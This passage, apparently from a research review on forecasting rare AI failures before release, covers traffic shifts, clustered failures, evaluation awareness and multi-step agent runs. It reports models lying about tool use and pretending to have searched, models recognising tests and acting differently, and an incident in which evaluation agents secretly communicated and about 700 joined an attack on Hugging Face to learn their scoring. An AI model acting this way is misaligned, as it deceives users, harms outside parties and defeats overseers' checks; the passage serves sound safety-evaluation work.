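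## Which assumptions hold in a real deployment?

An estimate can pass every check before release and still be wrong in deployment, because the developer runs those checks on test queries under test conditions. Users may send other kinds of queries, failures may arrive in bursts, and the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Long tasks may also fail in ways that don't appear in single answers.

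### When the queries change

Suppose 1% of traffic moves from ordinary queries to a kind with 1,000 times the failure rate. If ordinary queries fail at a rate f, the new overall rate is

0.99 × f + 0.01 × 1,000 × f = 10.99 × f,

or about eleven times the old one. With f = 10⁻⁶ and a billion queries, the expected number of failures rises from 1,000 to 10,990, and 91% of them come from the 1% of traffic that moved. Even a shift of 0.1% would double the rate.

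The change in queries is much easier to notice than the change in failures. A random sample of 1,000 queries after the shift would contain about ten of the new kind, but would have only about a 1% chance of producing a failure. If the developer has estimated the failure rate of each kind separately, perhaps by importance sampling, they can calculate the new overall rate by multiplying each rate by its new share of traffic and adding the results. A tail forecast is harder to correct, because its line was fitted to ten scores from the old mixture of queries.

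Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when test and deployment queries come from different distributions. They hope that past queries represent future ones for many kinds of risk, which would let a developer build the evaluation set from earlier usage or a small beta release. They accept that a beta release can't account for later changes, and that users may find new uses for a more capable model.

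They also acknowledge that attackers may adapt, though the attackers in their experiments did not. Suppose an attack needs six improvements in wording, and a random change achieves each one a tenth of the time. About one random query in a million would contain all six. An attacker who can recognise each improvement and keep it needs about 60 attempts on average. A forecast for the worst of n random queries can therefore be far too low for an attacker who makes n attempts and learns from each reply.

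### Predicted and observed rates at OpenAI

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) provides evidence on how well one model's ordinary chat traffic represents the next model's. It compares OpenAI's forecasts for new models with the rates OpenAI measured after release.

The researchers took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation after a user's message and had the new model write the next answer. A grading model checked these answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of answers showing each kind was the forecast for that kind. After release, the researchers ran the same grader on the new model's real conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, dating from August 2025 to March 2026.

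For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after release, but before looking at the outcomes. The table shows six of the 20 results as rates per 100,000 answers.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
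| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The worst forecast was 21 times too low. It was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

Across 60 forecasts for three models, the logarithms of the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91. A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some kinds of misbehaviour are many times as common as others in every model. A harder test is to predict better than a baseline that assumes each rate will be the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecast was closer than the baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better.

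Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed at least 1.5-fold, coming closer than a forecast of no change in eight of those 11 categories. However, a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, and selecting the ones that did puts the no-change forecast at a disadvantage. The simulation had a clearer advantage over OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Over three releases, it correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 changes of at least 1.5-fold in disallowed content, compared with seven for the difficult prompts.

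To find out where the errors came from, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations in the simulation. The resulting rates differed from the observed ones, which a perfect simulation would have reproduced. This mismatch explained most of the largest errors. The researchers suspect that their software for generating answers differed from the live product's, and say they have since fixed this. Without the mismatch, the largest error from using the earlier model's conversations would have been a factor of about 2.5.

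This is good evidence that past traffic can stand in for future traffic when failures are fairly common and the product changes little. But the sample left out business accounts, coding agents, API traffic, conversations with attached files and temporary chats. Failure rates also varied while a single model was deployed, often by more than they changed between successive models, although updates to OpenAI's system prompts may explain some of this.

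Even old public conversations were useful for forecasting. OpenAI had seen little reason to expect this, because people who agree to share their chats may avoid sensitive subjects and because people now use AI differently. The researchers had three of the models each answer 100,000 WildChat conversations collected in 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent traffic.

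Most of these failures occurred between once in 300 and once in 100,000 answers, much more often than the tail failures that the statistical methods are meant to estimate. The researchers also searched about 700,000 of GPT-5.4's real answers for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. Assuming their audit would catch any kind that appeared at least ten times, they concluded that no new kind occurred more often than about once in 35,000 answers, which means a billion answers could still contain nearly 29,000 examples of a single kind.

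Williams and colleagues intend their forecasts to inform release decisions, and suggest that developers publish them in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. But they make these forecasts by counting failures in simulated conversations, and a failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. They mention importance sampling, which oversamples risky conversations and then reweights them, as future work, so their results don't show how it or a tail forecast would perform in a release decision.

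### Failures that arrive together

The formula for aggregate risk treats answers as independent. In practice, a faulty update may affect every user at once, or a program may send the same dangerous query thousands of times.

Extreme value theory measures this clustering with the extremal index, θ (theta), which lies between 0 and 1. Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Some variations on the extremal index*, explain it for sequences whose statistical behaviour stays constant over time. If F(u) is the chance that one value is at most u, n independent values all stay at or below u with probability F(u)^n. For many dependent sequences and high levels of u, the probability is approximately

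F(u)^(nθ).

The largest of n dependent values therefore behaves like the largest of nθ independent ones. Under mild conditions, 1/θ is the average number of extreme values in a cluster. For example, suppose each value in a sequence is the largest of three neighbouring random numbers. One very large number then produces three large values in a row, so θ = 1/3.

The table shows what clustering does to a deployment that produces one failure on average.

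| Average cluster size | Extremal index | Chance of any failure | Average number of failures when any occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 63% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 28% | 3.5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% | about 100 |

A developer who wrongly assumes that failures are independent will overestimate the chance of at least one failure and underestimate how many will occur together. This mistake overstates the risk if a single failure would be a catastrophe, but it is dangerous if the developer can cope with one failure at a time and not with 100 at once.

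Clustering also lowers the worst-query risk for a given number of queries. With clusters of 100, the worst of 100,000 queries would typically resemble the worst of 1,000 independent ones. In the earlier worked forecast, that reduces the worst query's elicitation probability from 0.017 to 10⁻⁴.

However, clustering makes a test with no failures less reassuring. After m consecutive queries without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/(mθ) on the failure rate instead of 3/m. For a beta release that handles 1,000 queries without a failure, clusters of three (θ = 1/3) raise the bound from 0.3% to about 0.9%. A tester can avoid this problem by picking queries at random from a long record of traffic, but this breaks up the clusters, so θ can't be measured.

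The tester also cannot infer θ from ordinary correlation. Buriticá and colleagues discuss sequences in which each value is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus a new random number. If the multiple is 0.8 and the random numbers are normal, θ = 1 and the most extreme values occur singly. If the random numbers instead follow a t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails, θ = 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Two systems can therefore look equally correlated in everyday use but differ in how their worst failures cluster. The index is also hard to define when conditions change over time, a difficulty that Hüsler discussed in 1986, according to *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019). AI traffic changes with every new model and many news events, so an index measured in one month may not apply in the next.

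An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how badly the assumption of independence can fail for agents. The company had launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, each meant to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent AI evaluator METR, reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared software service and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that the agents achieved things together that they could not have achieved alone, so testing one agent at a time could not have measured that risk.

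The 700 agents all took part in one attack, so their failures were not independent. Counting the attack as a single event gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.025 to 5.6 for the average number of attacks per evaluation of this kind. Treating the agents as 700 independent failures would give a standard error of only about 4% of the failure rate.

The case is weak evidence of how often such clusters occur in released products. Many of the agents had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident primarily to an internal research prototype that the company did not plan to release. Still, agents in commercial use also share a model and often software services, so a developer would need evidence before treating their failures as independent.

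### Tests that the model recognises

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell apart 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. A model's score is how often it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect detection would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

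Williams and colleagues found a sharper contrast when GPT-5.2 classified records of its own behaviour. It labelled 99% to 100% of the records from six groups of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions, seemed to drive most of its judgments.

These figures show how well models can detect an evaluation when asked, but models may not consider the possibility unprompted. Their written reasoning gives more direct evidence of whether they do. In tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly about being in an evaluation 27% of the time, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate of about 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one of Anthropic's alignment evaluations. The true rates could be higher, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning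 it in its reasoning.

It is less clear how recognition changes behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 open models on 200 harmful requests, varying how the prompt described the situation. The models complied with 18.0% of the original requests on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, but it fell further, to 12.2%, when the prompt said that the situation was real. Describing the situation as hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one model, Qwen2-7B.

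Nayan and colleagues argue that benchmark results overstate safety, but their averages don't support this as a simple rule, since behaviour was slightly safer when the situation was described as real than when it was described as graded. Neither description reproduces real use, and a model that is told a situation is real may take this as a sign that it is being tested.

Li and colleagues note that a model might behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it believes its actions have no consequences. A test can also create a motive for misbehaviour, as it did in the incident at OpenAI. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them, and an ordinary user's task usually has no such scoring system.

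Suppose a model detects that it is being tested and becomes ten times less likely to fail on every query. Importance sampling would then give estimates that are ten times too low. More samples wouldn't help, because they would only make the estimate of the failure probability under test more precise. Splitting would have the same total error, spread over its stages.

The error in a tail forecast would depend on how far it extrapolates. In the earlier worked forecast, the 1-in-100 and 1-in-1,000 queries would appear to have p = 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. The forecast for the 1-in-100,000 query would fall from 0.017 to 0.003, about six times too low. The forecast frequency of queries with p above 0.5 would fall from one in 2.4 billion to one in 225 billion, more than 90 times too low. If the model failed more often in tests than in use, these forecasts would be too high instead.

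The main accuracy checks on these methods can't detect this problem. Jones and colleagues measured their evaluation and deployment sets under the same conditions, and Angell and colleagues compared importance sampling with ordinary answers to the same prompts. If the models recognised the tests, that would affect both sides of each comparison together.

Starting from real conversations should reduce the bias. In the OpenAI study, all three measures of evaluation awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use. A tester could apply importance sampling or splitting to the same conversations. Where tests and real use still differ, *The Evaluation Differential* proposes an audit that limits the safety claim to what the evidence supports. A developer might then claim a failure rate under stated test conditions without claiming that the rate is the same in real use.

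### Conversations and agent runs

An elicitation probability describes one answer to one query, but a coding agent may take hundreds of steps in one run. Let h be the chance that a step fails when no earlier step has failed. If h stays constant, the chance of at least one failure in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. If h is 10⁻⁵ and a run has 500 steps, about one run in 200 fails.

A tester who knows only the average share of failing steps can't calculate the chance that a run fails, because failures may cluster within runs. If runs have 500 steps, one step in 100,000 fails on average, and each failed run contains 50 failing steps, then only one run in 10,000 fails. Similarly, suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of success at each of 20 turns in a conversation. The chance of at least one success is 64% if the turns are independent, but only 5% if the attacker succeeds at every turn in 5% of conversations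 and never in the rest. Estimates for separate turns, like those of Wang and colleagues, can't distinguish these cases.

The tester also has to account for what users and tools do between the model's answers. In importance sampling, each user reply contributes the same factor to the conversation's probability under the target model and under the proposal, which is a model altered to fail more often. These factors cancel in the weight, so the tester doesn't have to calculate them. But the tester still needs realistic replies, and can't ask the public to talk to the altered model. A simulated user can supply the replies, but any difference from real users will affect the estimate.

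For ordinary chat, single answers may approximate whole conversations well enough. The ChatGPT forecasts were based on regenerating only the next answer, and using several turns did not meaningfully improve them in preliminary experiments. Forecasting is harder for agents because an unreleased model can't safely act on live systems.

Williams and colleagues tried to solve this with about 120,000 coding-agent runs by OpenAI employees. A second model simulated the tools' responses. To make them realistic, the researchers gave this model the original run, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model then tried to tell real continuations from simulated ones. It was wrong 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked the extra information, the error rate was only 11.6%.

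The researchers had tuned the simulator against this kind of judge. A simulation can also look realistic and still get rare events wrong. The researchers note that unexpected tool failures often lead agents to misbehave. If real tools fail in an unusual way once in 10,000 runs and the simulated ones never do, the estimate will omit every failure that starts this way.

A tail forecast can avoid modelling individual steps by treating a whole task as one query. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* does this for agents crossing a small grid. Longer tasks require much more computation. Repeating each of 1,000 tasks 100 times, at 500 steps a run, would take 50 million steps and still could not measure per-task failure probabilities much below 1%. The tester would also have to simulate the users and tools in every run.

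The table compares these assumptions across the three families of methods. It also includes the assumption that the riskiest cases in the sample represent the riskiest cases in deployment. "Untested" means that the main language-model experiments either did not examine the assumption or were designed so that it held.

| Assumption | Tail forecast | Importance sampling | Splitting and related simulation | Main evidence |
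|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries in use resemble test queries | Untested | Untested for new requests | Contradicted for a new style of attack | Traffic from an earlier model caused errors of at most about 2.5 times (Williams and colleagues); a new attack caused a 42% error before recalibration (Wang and colleagues) |
| Failures are independent | Untested | Not needed for one query; untested for totals | Not needed for one query; untested for totals | Contradicted for agents sharing a service, about 700 of which joined one attack (METR) |
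| The model behaves alike in tests and in use | Untested | Untested | Untested | Models can recognise tests (Li and colleagues), but the direction of any bias varies (Nayan and colleagues) |
| One answer is the right unit | Untested for long runs | Untested beyond single answers | Untested for whole conversations and long runs | Supported for ordinary chat by preliminary experiments (Williams and colleagues) |
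| The riskiest cases in the sample represent those in use | Contradicted on toxic prompts | Supported down to about 10⁻⁴; untested below | Supported for the best learned score; contradicted for others | Forecasts were too low for all eleven models (*Training Agents to Fail Predictably*); estimates matched direct counts (Angell and colleagues); errors ranged from 2.6% to 56.6% (Wang and colleagues) |
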